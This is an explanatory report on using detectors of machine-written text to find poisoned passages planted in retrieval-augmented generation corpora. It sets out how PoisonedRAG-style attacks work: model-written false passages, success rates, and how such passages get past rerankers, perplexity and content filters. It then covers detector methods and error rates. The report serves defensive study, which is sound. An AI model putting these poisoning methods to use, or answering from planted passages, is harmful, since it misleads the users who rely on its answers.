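# Detecting Machine-Written Text as a Way to Find Poisoned Documents in Retrieval Systems

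## Planted passages in retrieval systems and what a detector would have to show

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, date the technique to 2020 and a research team at Facebook, now Meta. RAG addresses two weaknesses of language models: their knowledge stops where their training data stops, and they sometimes produce plausible but wrong answers. AI search services such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews rely on it.

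Retrieval makes a system's answers depend on the corpus, so anyone who can add text to the corpus can try to steer the answers. Text added for that purpose is called a planted passage here, and a poisoned one in much of the security literature. Attackers often have a language model write it, and existing software can score how likely a text is to be machine-written. Defenders want to know whether a passage was planted, so such a detector helps them only to the extent that planted passages are machine-written and other passages are not.

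### How a false passage reaches the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index. When a question Q arrives, the system computes its vector f(Q) and scores every chunk T by how similar their vectors are, for instance with the dot product f(Q) · f(T). It keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, often five. Many commercial systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the question and each candidate together and reorders the shortlist. Finally, the system puts the remaining chunks and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

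Suppose a user asks who runs OpenAI. The retriever finds five passages that name Sam Altman, and the model answers "Sam Altman". Then someone adds a passage to the corpus stating that Tim Cook, long the head of Apple, has joined OpenAI as its chief executive. If the retriever returns that passage and the model relies on it, the next user who asks gets the wrong name.

This example comes from *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), an attack study that much of the later work builds on. They assume an attacker who cannot read the corpus or query the system's language model but can add a few texts to the corpus. This is a modest assumption, since the attacker might edit Wikipedia, put up a website that the system will crawl, or, as an insider, add a file to a company's document store. They cite an earlier estimate that a malicious editor could tamper with at least 6.5% of Wikipedia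 articles.

A planted passage has to meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). Baselines from Zou and colleagues show that neither condition is enough alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia, they planted texts that only repeated the target question. These filled all five retrieval slots but produced the wrong answer just 3% of the time, because they contained no answer. Texts with only the false story took about half of the slots and produced the wrong answer 69% of the time. Passages that opened with the question and continued with the false story met both conditions and succeeded for 97% of the questions.

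A language model writes only the false story. The attacker gives it the question and the wrong answer, and asks for a passage of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. The attacker then puts the question to a model with only this passage as context, and tries again if the model does not give the wrong answer. Using GPT-4 to write the passages, Zou and colleagues needed an average of 1.2 to 2.7 requests per passage, depending on the dataset. The Tim Cook story is three sentences and 41 words long.

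The researchers planted five such passages per target question in corpora of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the target questions, respectively. The size of the corpus hardly matters, since the planted passages compete only with the few texts that are relevant to the same question. The attack's success depends on how many of the five retrieved passages are planted. On Natural Questions, one planted passage changed the answer 48% of the time, two 76%, three 84%, four 90%, and five every time. Other users would notice nothing, because the system retrieved planted passages for only 0.3% of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed.

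Later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricted the attacker to a single planted text per question and still reported effective attacks. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reran the original attack on 500 questions with a newer answering model. Adding an ordinary reranker cut the attack's success rate from about 73% to between 32% and 35%. They had trained the reranker only on harmless text, and they attached the target question to every candidate, which removed the planted passage's advantage. The 97% figure therefore applies to a system without a reranker. Success on about a third of targeted questions is still high, and the same paper presents an attack that gets past rerankers.

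### Why attackers use a model, and why that suggests a detector

A person could write 41 false words about Tim Cook without help, but a language model makes it easy to do the same for a thousand questions. The model doesn't have to be strong. When Zou and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, to write the passages, the attack still succeeded for 92% of the Natural Questions targets.

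Models also write fluently, and that defeats an older kind of filter. Some earlier attacks used strings of near-random characters, tuned to fool the retriever, and a defender could catch those by their perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Zou and colleagues tried this against their own passages and found that any threshold strict enough to catch most of them also threw out a large share of the clean corpus. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, repeated the test with a threshold at the 99th percentile of harmless text. It missed every one of the original PoisonedRAG passages. (The result does not carry over to all planted text. On passages that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same template for a medical corpus, the threshold missed only 6%.)

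A language model can write many versions of the same story, each worded differently, so a filter that deletes exact duplicates removes none of them. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, such a filter did not change the attack's success rate.

So the planted passage is clean, relevant and unique, and a defender who looks for defects in it will probably find none. The remaining idea is to treat its fluency as the clue. Model-written text tends to be more predictable to another model than human prose is, and many detectors use some version of that regularity. If attackers write their passages with models, perhaps defenders can find them by searching the corpus for model-written text.

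That inference has three premises. The first is that the attacker used a model. The second is that the model leaves recognisable traces in a text of some 40 words, part of which only repeats the user's question. Geng and Poibeau (2025) note in their review, *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, that detectors tend to do worse on short texts. The third is that the legitimate passages around the planted one mostly lack those traces. This surely holds for the December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Zou and colleagues used in one test, because hardly anyone was writing encyclopedia articles with language models then, but it may not hold for a system that searches today's web.

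### Who wrote it, whether it is true, and why it is there

Whether a machine wrote a passage, whether the passage is false, and whether someone planted it are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, but evidence on one may be almost no help in answering another.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested separately whether a detector could recognise machine-written text and whether it could recognise false text. They imagined two people using the same autocomplete tool to extend news articles, one accepting its suggestions only when they were correct and the other only when they were false. They trained a detector on examples of each kind, basing it on Grover, a language model built to write and recognise fake news. It distinguished human articles from those containing machine-written text with 94 to 95%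 accuracy, even when the machine had added only one sentence. Its accuracy fell to 71% when it had to distinguish false additions from true ones, and part of that accuracy came from the false additions happening to be longer. A classifier that used only length reached 56%, and the detector reached 62% on short additions.

In a second test, they took a set of New York Times articles and flipped two negations in each. The detector scored 53%, little better than chance. Two volunteers also tried the autocomplete task, and the one who could consult outside sources did clearly better than the one who, like the detector, had only the text.

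The models in that study are now very old, and current detectors are better at recognising machine-written text, but that seems unlikely to help them identify false text. People who lie may write differently from people who don't, but a language model writes true and false passages in the same style, so the style is little evidence of whether a passage is true.

Checking a passage for false claims also doesn't reliably show whether someone planted it. An old web page that names a company's former chief executive as the current one is false today, though nobody planted it. Conversely, some of the passages that GPT-4 wrote for Zou and colleagues were set in "an alternate universe" where John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera*. Such a passage asserts nothing false if read as fiction, so a fact-checker might reasonably let it through, even though it was written only to make a system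 name the wrong composer.

*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) observes that a PoisonedRAG passage has to pack the words of the question and the wrong answer into little space, while an ordinary passage on the subject covers a broader context. The paper's filter measures that density. The signal follows from the two conditions a planted passage must meet, so it should show up whether a person or a model wrote the passage. It may also be fragile. Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the repeated question from the front of the original PoisonedRAG passages. The retriever still found 93% of them, while the miss rate of RAGuard, a different filter that also uses the content of passages, rose from 19% to 76%.

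A passage can be written by a person or a machine, and it can be legitimate or planted. All four combinations occur. The Tim Cook passage is machine-written and planted. The Wikipedia text that credits William Chatterton Dix with the words of the carol "What Child Is This?" is human-written and legitimate. It was in the PoisonedRAG corpus and, in one case, led GPT-4 to the right answer despite a planted passage that credited John Newton.

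Machine-written text can be legitimate. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, for example, the careful user has a model draft the text and then checks it, and the result is true. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires a clear label on "AI-generated or AI-manipulated" text on matters of public interest from 2 August 2026. A labelling rule makes sense only if publishing the text is otherwise acceptable.

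Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* gives an example of the fourth combination, a human author with a planted purpose. In it, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes writing an article for a little-visited personal website in which he ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim.

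A perfect detector of machine authorship would flag the Tim Cook passage and pass the carol, as the defender wants. But it would also flag the honest, checked article and pass the hot dog ranking. Improving the detector can't fix these two errors, because it already identifies the authorship of all four texts correctly.

### Where machine-written text begins

Geng and Poibeau compared the definitions of machine-written text in three earlier papers and found no agreement on what detectors are supposed to detect. One definition covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended". Another covers the output of any text-generation pipeline built on a neural language model. A third covers only text that is cohesive, grammatical and relevant, which seems to exclude a model's failed outputs.

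An engineer might write a report in Japanese and have a model translate it into English. The report is machine-written if that means a model chose the words, but not if it means a model supplied the content. The choice of definition doesn't affect whether the report is honest, but it might affect whether a detector flags it.

Polishing is harder still, because the model changes only some of the words. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) reports that GLTR, an early detector, flagged about 7% of untouched human texts and about 41% of human texts after GPT-4o had made extremely minor improvements. The extra flags are false alarms for a teacher checking whether a student wrote an essay, but correct detections for someone checking whether a model changed the text at all.

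One response is to measure how much a model contributed to a text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses an edit ratio, which is the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. If a model replaces 30 words in a passage of 100, the ratio is 0.3. Untouched human text gets 0 and fully generated text gets 1.

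Evidence from Shan and colleagues suggests that a detector's score does not simply rise along that scale. They compared about 45,000 human and generated texts with some 273,000 edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary and more even word use than human text. Edited text was only slightly more varied than the originals, and its word use was slightly less even. Editing seems to change text differently from generation, so a detector trained on fully generated text may not recognise edited text. Several recent detectors therefore add a third class for edited or mixed text, and *MixDetect* (2026) also tries to locate the edits word by word.

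A workable convention is to call a text machine-written when its wording came mainly from a language model, and to treat rewritten and mixed texts as borderline. Planted passages can be borderline too. If an attacker has a model change one name in a genuine article about OpenAI, the result is false on the point that matters to the attack, but almost all of its wording is still human.

### Counting a detector's errors

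Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. In a made-up example, a fairly good detector scores a collection of 1,000 passages.

| Passages | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, legitimate | 800 | 40 |
| Machine-written, legitimate | 190 | 171 |
| Machine-written, planted | 10 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 220 |

The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Both rates measure how well the detector distinguishes machine-written from human-written text, and it does this well.

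Precision here is the share of flagged passages that were planted, which is 9 of 220, or about 4%. Most of the other flagged passages were legitimate, but the detector had correctly identified 171 of them as machine-written. The likelihood ratio compares how often planted and legitimate passages get flagged. The detector flags 90% of the planted passages and 211 of the 990 legitimate ones, about 21%, so a flag is roughly four times as common among planted passages. A flag is therefore evidence that a passage was planted, but weak grounds for deleting it. If people had written all 990 legitimate passages, the same detector would have flagged only about 50 of them, and the ratio would be 18.

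These figures all depend on the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. Suppose the positives are two machine-written texts that score 0.9 and 0.6, and the negatives are two human-written texts that score 0.7 and 0.2. The machine-written text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%. A high AUROC for separating machine-written from human-written text doesn't show that a detector can separate planted from legitimate text.

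A detector can also have a good AUROC and a useless threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 catches neither machine-written text, and the AUROC is still 75%. Kumar and Sahaym found a severe case of this in their own filter, which looks for planted passages rather than machine authorship. After they padded the planted medical texts to the length of ordinary ones, the filter's AUROC was still 95%. It missed 32% of the planted texts at a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean ones, and 99% at the threshold it was set to use. They also reviewed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning, and 12 gave no false positive rate at the threshold the defence would use.

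## How detectors of machine-written text work

Most detectors belong to one of two families. Statistical detectors take an existing language model and measure how closely a text follows its predictions. Researchers call them zero-shot, because they need no examples of machine-written text. Trained classifiers do need examples, usually thousands of texts of known authorship. (A watermark, a hidden pattern that a model's provider adds during generation, is a separate technique and needs the provider's cooperation.)

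### Perplexity

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token, usually with some randomness. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the token after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11.

The detector can apply the same calculation to existing text. It runs the model over the text and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The table shows this for a five-word sentence, using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

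| Word | Probability given the words before it | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Altman | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| now | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| runs | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| OpenAI | 0.5 | −0.69 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.001. In a longer text such products become unmanageably small, so detectors add the logarithms instead. Here they add up to about −6.9, and dividing by five gives an average log-likelihood of −1.38. Perplexity is e raised to the same number without the minus sign, which comes to about 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. For a text of L tokens, the general formula is

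log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over all positions.

In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain why machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. A model's predictions reflect how people write collectively, so the model favours statistically likely words, while an individual picks words to express a particular meaning. Perplexity alone detects text from older models fairly well. When Bao and colleagues ranked texts by average log-likelihood, the AUROC was 94% for ChatGPT's output and 82% for GPT-4's.

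Changing the last word of the example to "Apple" makes the sentence false. If the model gives "Apple" a probability of 0.0005, the perplexity rises from 4 to about 16, and the sentence looks more human. One such word would raise the perplexity of a 40-word passage by about a fifth, and that of a 400-word passage by less than 2%. The effect is small, but it helps the attacker, whose passage has to contain an unlikely claim.

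### Correcting for an unusual subject

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) shows that raw perplexity can be a badly misleading sign of machine writing. Hans and colleagues had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result, about a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" who studies black holes, had a higher perplexity than the average human text. The words were likely given the prompt, which asked for a capybara and astrophysics, but a detector has only the answer and gives the combination a low probability. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem. Human text can also have very low perplexity, as when a person continues "1, 2, 3" with "4, 5, 6".

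Planted passages have a mild version of the problem. When an attacker asks a model for a story in which Tim Cook runs OpenAI, the prompt makes that odd claim likely, but the detector scores the text without the prompt, so the claim looks surprising. Detectors usually correct for this by comparing how surprising the text is with how surprising a model's own choices would be at the same points. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, the two best-known statistical detectors, make this comparison in different ways.

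Fast-DetectGPT makes the comparison by sampling. It keeps the real text fixed and, at each position, draws a replacement token from the model's predictions given the real words before it. By default it draws 10,000 sets of replacements, which is quick because the model has to process the text only once. It then computes

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

where log p(x) is the log-likelihood of the real text, μ is the average log-likelihood of the replacements, and σ is their standard deviation. The score is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the real words are more probable than the model's typical choices. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written texts scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

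Suppose an ordinary passage has a log-likelihood of −60, and its replacements average −69 with a standard deviation of 3. Its score is 3. A passage about the capybara might have a log-likelihood of −90, which a detector using raw perplexity would classify as human-written. But its replacements would be improbable too, and if they average −99 with the same standard deviation, the score is again 3.

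Fast-DetectGPT improved on an earlier detector, DetectGPT, which had a second model rewrite the text about a hundred times and then scored every rewrite. Fast-DetectGPT was more accurate and much faster, taking about 4 minutes on one set of news texts that took DetectGPT about 22 hours. When one model does both the sampling and the scoring, the numerator of the fraction is the log-likelihood plus the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was at each position in the text. On text from five older open models, entropy alone had an AUROC of 50% (no better than guessing), likelihood alone had 87%, and Fast-DetectGPT had 99%.

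Those tests used the same model that had written the text. A defender rarely knows which model an attacker used, so they have to substitute another. With small open models as substitutes, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 96% on ChatGPT's text and 91% on GPT-4's.

Binoculars, the detector of Hans and colleagues, replaces the sampling with a second model. Its score is

B = log-perplexity / log-cross-perplexity

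The top of the fraction is the ordinary log-perplexity of the text under one model. The bottom is the average surprise of one model at the predictions of the other. A single position with only three possible next words shows the arithmetic. Model A gives the words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and model B gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Weighting B's surprise at each word by A's probabilities gives

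−(0.5 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.4 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 1.05

If the text continues with the first word, A's surprise is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and the ratio is 0.66. If it continues with the third, A's surprise is 1.61 and the ratio is 1.53. The real detector averages both quantities over the whole text before dividing. An unusual subject makes both models' predictions less certain, so the numerator and denominator both increase.

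Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, two closely related open models from 2023. Human texts score about 1 on average, and any text scoring below 0.901 is classified as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. DetectGPT classified it as human-written, and GPTZero, a commercial detector, estimated a 49.71% chance that it was machine-written.

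Neither correction helps with text that the models have memorised. The US Constitution scores 0.76 on Binoculars, well inside the machine range, and two more of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried also fall below the threshold. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) lists a website hosting the Bible among its false alarms. A retrieval system's corpus often consists of reference texts that many other sites have copied, so some legitimate passages may look machine-written simply because the detector's model has seen them many times.

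### Garbled text is at the other end of the scale

A detector of machine-written text flags passages whose perplexity is too low, meaning that their wording is too predictable. Perplexity filters against garbled attack strings instead reject text whose perplexity is too high. Ordinary human prose lies between the two thresholds.

Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on random sequences of tokens, which resemble the garbled strings of early attacks. The random sequences scored about 1.35 on average, further from the machine range than human writing is. The detector classifies them as human with high confidence because a language model would almost never produce them.

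Fluent planted passages tend to score lower than human prose on this scale, which probably explains why Zou and colleagues found no upper limit that filtered out those passages but kept the clean documents.

### Trained classifiers

A typical trained classifier starts from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, or its relative DeBERTa. These models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning. The developer adds a final layer with two outputs, human and machine, and trains the whole network on labeled examples. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) did this with RoBERTa, using data from a detection competition. RoBERTa reached an F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, of 0.76 for machine-written text, and Binoculars reached 0.75. A much cruder classifier scored 0.72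 using only five features, such as average word length and the variation in sentence length.

Training does not specify which differences between human and machine text the classifier should use. If the human examples are mostly forum posts and the machine examples are mostly tidy essays, the classifier can do well in training by recognising tidy essays. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) treats it as an open question whether modern detectors learn general features of machine-written language or quirks of their datasets.

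Detectors can fail on text from newer models. In tests by Bao and colleagues, OpenAI's two RoBERTa detectors, trained to recognise text from its 2019 model GPT-2, had AUROCs of 57% and 56% on GPT-4's text. On stories, the larger detector's AUROC was only 38%, which is worse than guessing. Performance also varies by genre. GPTZero had an AUROC of 98% on GPT-4's news articles but only 83% on its stories, and Bao and colleagues suspect that GPTZero's training data was mostly news.

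Statistical detectors can also perform worse on some genres than on others. In *Robust LLM-Generated Text Detection through Matched Conditional-Response Probing*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars on output from older GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its AUROC was almost 100% on essays, 78% on Yelp reviews and 70% on computer code.

The commercial detector Pangram is a classifier whose training is designed to remove accidental differences between human and machine text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) calls the method hard negative mining with synthetic mirrors. A hard negative is a human text that the current classifier wrongly flags as machine-written. For each one, a language model writes a mirror, which is a text on the same subject and of similar length, and both texts are added to the next round of training. Because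 topic and length don't distinguish the two, the classifier has to learn to separate them by how they are written.

Later versions of Pangram score parts of a document separately. Version 3.1 does this by splitting the input into windows (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026, *Pangram 3.1*). *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%.

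### Choosing a threshold

A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. On RAID, a large benchmark for detectors, lowering Binoculars' false positive rate from 5% to 1% raises its miss rate from 20% to 27%, according to figures that He and Govindan collected. In another evaluation, the same change raises the miss rate from 33% to 42%. Bao and colleagues report that Fast-DetectGPT detects 98% of stories written by ChatGPT at a 10% false positive rate, and 87% at a 1% rate.

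A retrieval system needs a false positive rate much lower than 1%. The Natural Questions corpus in the PoisonedRAG experiments has about 2.7 million texts, so a detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 27,000 of them, and one with a 0.01% rate would still wrongly flag about 270. Hans and colleagues report results at 0.01%.

A threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.01% on one collection may give a very different rate on another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors on 20,100 older web pages used as a control group. An open detector flagged 1,593 of them, almost 8%, while Pangram 4 flagged 2. The two detectors flagged no pages in common, so the open detector's flags were almost certainly errors.

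The writer's background can also affect a detector's accuracy. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. Those were older detectors. Binoculars, a newer one, correctly classified about 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English, with or without grammar corrections. But detectors are still sensitive to style. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised the machine scores from some of the 13 detectors and lowered those from others, and for seven detectors the shift was large enough to matter in practice.

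So a defender has to set the detector's threshold using human-written documents from the system's own corpus. This is straightforward for a collection of old encyclopedia articles, but harder for a corpus that grows every day, because the defender can be less sure which documents people wrote.

### Accuracy on recent models

Binoculars and similar detectors worked well until the newest models were released. He and Govindan built a system that finds websites consisting mostly of machine-written text by combining the Binoculars scores of 15 pages per site. It missed 1.5% of test sites written by eight models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.6, and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. They then generated seven sites with each of nine newer models. The system missed every site written by GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3. Median scores for those five models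 were between 0.941 and 0.977, close to the human average.

Binoculars still caught most sites written by some other 2026 models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. It probably missed sites by the newest models because they no longer write the way a Falcon model from 2023 predicts. Switching to another open detector helped only partly. Binoculars missed every site from an updated commercial website builder, and the best alternative still missed 43% of them.

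Statistical detectors may therefore still catch text that attackers generate with an old model such as Llama-2-7B, but they are of little use against attackers who pay for a current one.

Commercial classifiers do much better, though not consistently. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three of them on passages of about 500 words that three frontier models had written from plain prompts, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts shortly after the release of GPT-5.4. *SnapJudge* (2026) introduced its own detectors for mathematical writing and compared them with Pangram 4 on newly released models. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested Pangram 4.1.

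| Detector | Machine-written texts | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts detected | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.2 | Abstracts by GPT-5.4, just after its release | 0 of 100 | 34% | *Hitting a Moving Target* |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain prompts | 0 of 495 | 297 of 297 | Epoch AI |
| GPTZero | The same | 0 of 495 | 295 of 297 | Epoch AI |
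| Originality.ai | The same | 19 of 495 | 296 of 297 | Epoch AI |
| Pangram 4 | Mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra | about 0.004% (company figure) | 11% | *SnapJudge* |
| SnapJudge's text detector | The same | 0.005% | 27%, or 65% after retraining | *SnapJudge* |
| Pangram 4.1 | Fully machine-written documents | 0.00% | 97% | *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* |

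False positives are rare almost everywhere in the table, and 16 of Originality.ai's 19 were passages of fiction. Detection rates range from 11% to 100%, and much of the difference seems to depend on how new the generating model is. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. An updated version did much better on GPT-5.4. SnapJudge improved from 27% to 65% after training on only 269 passages by GPT-6 Astra and 881 by Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.5% of its training data. Retraining works, but it can start only after a new model is released, and an attacker can use the model in the meantime.

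Subject matter probably explains some of the rest. He and Govindan ran Pangram on 660 blog posts from the updated website builder and 660 web pages from 2014, and it classified all 1,320 correctly. On the same pages, any single Binoculars threshold would have got at least 37.5% wrong. Blog posts are very different from mathematical proofs. In a second test, where models imitated a particular author after reading five samples, Epoch AI also found scientific text the hardest to detect. Pangram missed 25 of 99 scientific passages but only one of 99 passages of fiction. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram 3.3.2 missed between 27% and 45% of abstracts that models had rewritten, depending on the field, while wrongly flagging one human abstract in 5,000. The miss rate also varied strongly with the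 version of the model that did the rewriting.

The results on scientific text are probably more relevant to a company's medical or technical document store. A defender could retrain a classifier on passages from the system's own subject area, or skip detectors and ask a frontier model whether a passage is machine-written. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* found that prompted models rarely mistake human documents for machine-written ones, and that more capable models are better at the task.

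Cost limits the use of these detectors. He and Govindan spent about $100 on a small test of Pangram and estimate that classifying 100,000 websites with it would cost over $100,000. Binoculars would classify the same number for about $300.

### Short passages

Most of these results come from texts of several hundred words, while the planted passages in the PoisonedRAG experiments have around 40. He and Govindan cite a dataset on which Binoculars missed 4% of machine-written texts at 256 tokens and 20% at 128. In English, 128 tokens are roughly 100 words, more than twice the length of a planted passage.

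Short texts are harder to classify, mostly for a statistical reason. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT average evidence over tokens, and each token is weak evidence because people often use likely words and models sometimes produce unlikely ones. If the tokens were independent, the noise in the average would fall with the square root of the number of tokens, so a 64-token text would have twice the noise of a 256-token text.

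Short texts are harder to classify than their length alone suggests. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) shows that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so each additional token adds less new evidence than an independent one would. It also shows that scores fluctuate most at the beginning of a text, where the model has little context to predict from. A planted passage may therefore end before the scores settle.

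Shportko and Verbitsky measured how much the Binoculars scores of human and machine-written texts differ at various text lengths. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It rose from 0.04 at 32 tokens to 0.28 at 512, with the gains levelling off somewhere beyond 256. At the length of a typical planted passage, the two distributions overlap almost completely.

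A trained classifier doesn't average token scores in this way, but it also needs context. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, illustrates this with phrases such as "a chance to delve into the", which are too short for anyone to attribute. Pangram therefore set a minimum of 50 words, and version 3.1 required 75. The Tim Cook passage has 41 words, so it would fall short of 50 even with a six-word question in front.

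He and Govindan avoided the problem of short texts by discarding every page with fewer than 200 tokens, which removed about two-thirds of the English pages in their main sample. A defender can't do that, because a short passage can mislead the system as well as a long one. Running the detector on whole documents before the system cuts them into chunks may help. An attacker who publishes a full web page would then give the detector several hundred words, but one who adds two sentences to an existing article would not.

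## Controlled tests of detectors on planted false passages

The most direct test of whether a detector helps is to mix planted passages with genuine ones and see which it flags. Researchers have run only a few such tests with detectors of machine-written text. The fullest appeared in 2023, before PoisonedRAG. In it, detectors did very well when their training examples came from the same attack as the planted passages, and much worse otherwise. Later work has mostly confirmed this result.

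### False passages in Wikipedia and the news

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, examined how much machine-written falsehoods could harm question-answering systems and whether a detector could limit the harm. They used a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 to write one document for each question, and compared four ways of writing it. They illustrate these with a question about the lowest vaccine effectiveness that Anthony Fauci, the American infectious-disease expert, was hoping for in June 2020. The right answer is 70 to 75%, and the planted answer is 50%.

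In the first method, the model gets only the question and writes a background document to answer it. It isn't told to write anything false, so any errors are its own. In the second, the model also gets the wrong answer and writes a document that supports it, which is close to what a PoisonedRAG attacker does. In the third, the model gets a real article written by a person and changes as few details as possible to make it support the wrong answer. In the Fauci example, it changes the success rate in a news report on a vaccine trial from 98% to 50%. In the fourth, it restates the wrong answer in ten different ways. This produces a repetitive list meant only to mislead a machine, and it would fool few people.

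The researchers planted these documents in two collections. The first was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words and paired with 1,500 questions from Natural Questions. The second was a news collection of 3.3 million passages, paired with 1,534 questions about COVID-19 news from 2020. The planted text made up at most about 0.02% of the first collection and 0.1% of the second.

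They then tested four question-answering systems, pairing each of two retrievers with each of two answering models. The retrievers were BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares vectors. The three deliberate methods reduced the number of correct answers by 14% to 87%. The largest drop came from the list of ten restatements in the Wikipedia collection, with BM25 as the retriever and GPT-3.5 as the answering model, where accuracy fell from 28% to under 4%. BM25 ranks passages higher when they share words with the question, and the list repeats those words ten times. For 97% of the questions, at least one planted passage reached the top ten.

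Pan and colleagues tested a detector as one of three defences. They fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier to separate planted passages from genuine ones, using the ten passages that DPR ranked highest for each question in Natural Questions. They trained it on 12,000 passages from four-fifths of the questions and tested it on 3,000 from the rest. Each planted document was only one or two passages long, so most of the ten passages were genuine.

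A real defender would rarely have training examples from the attacker's own model and prompt. The researchers therefore trained a second version on 12,000 passages from an existing dataset, which pairs real Wikipedia text with GPT-3's continuations of Wikipedia articles. They chose this dataset because its passages resemble the test passages in genre, topic and length. The table shows both versions' results and the damage each kind of passage caused in one of the systems, DPR with an answering model called FiD. Before the attack, this system answered 49.7% of the Wikipedia questions correctly.

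| What GPT-3.5 had to write | Correct answers after planting | AUROC, matching training data | AUROC, other training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document that answers the question | 47.4% | no test | no test |
| A document that supports the wrong answer | 42.3% | 99.7% | 64.8% |
| A real article with minimal changes | 42.8% | 91.4% | 50.7% |
| The wrong answer in ten versions | 30.5% | 99.8% | 52.6% |

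The classifier ranked almost every planted passage above almost every genuine one when it was trained on matching data. When trained on the other data, it did little better than guessing on two of the three kinds, even though GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are closely related and the researchers had tried to match the data well.

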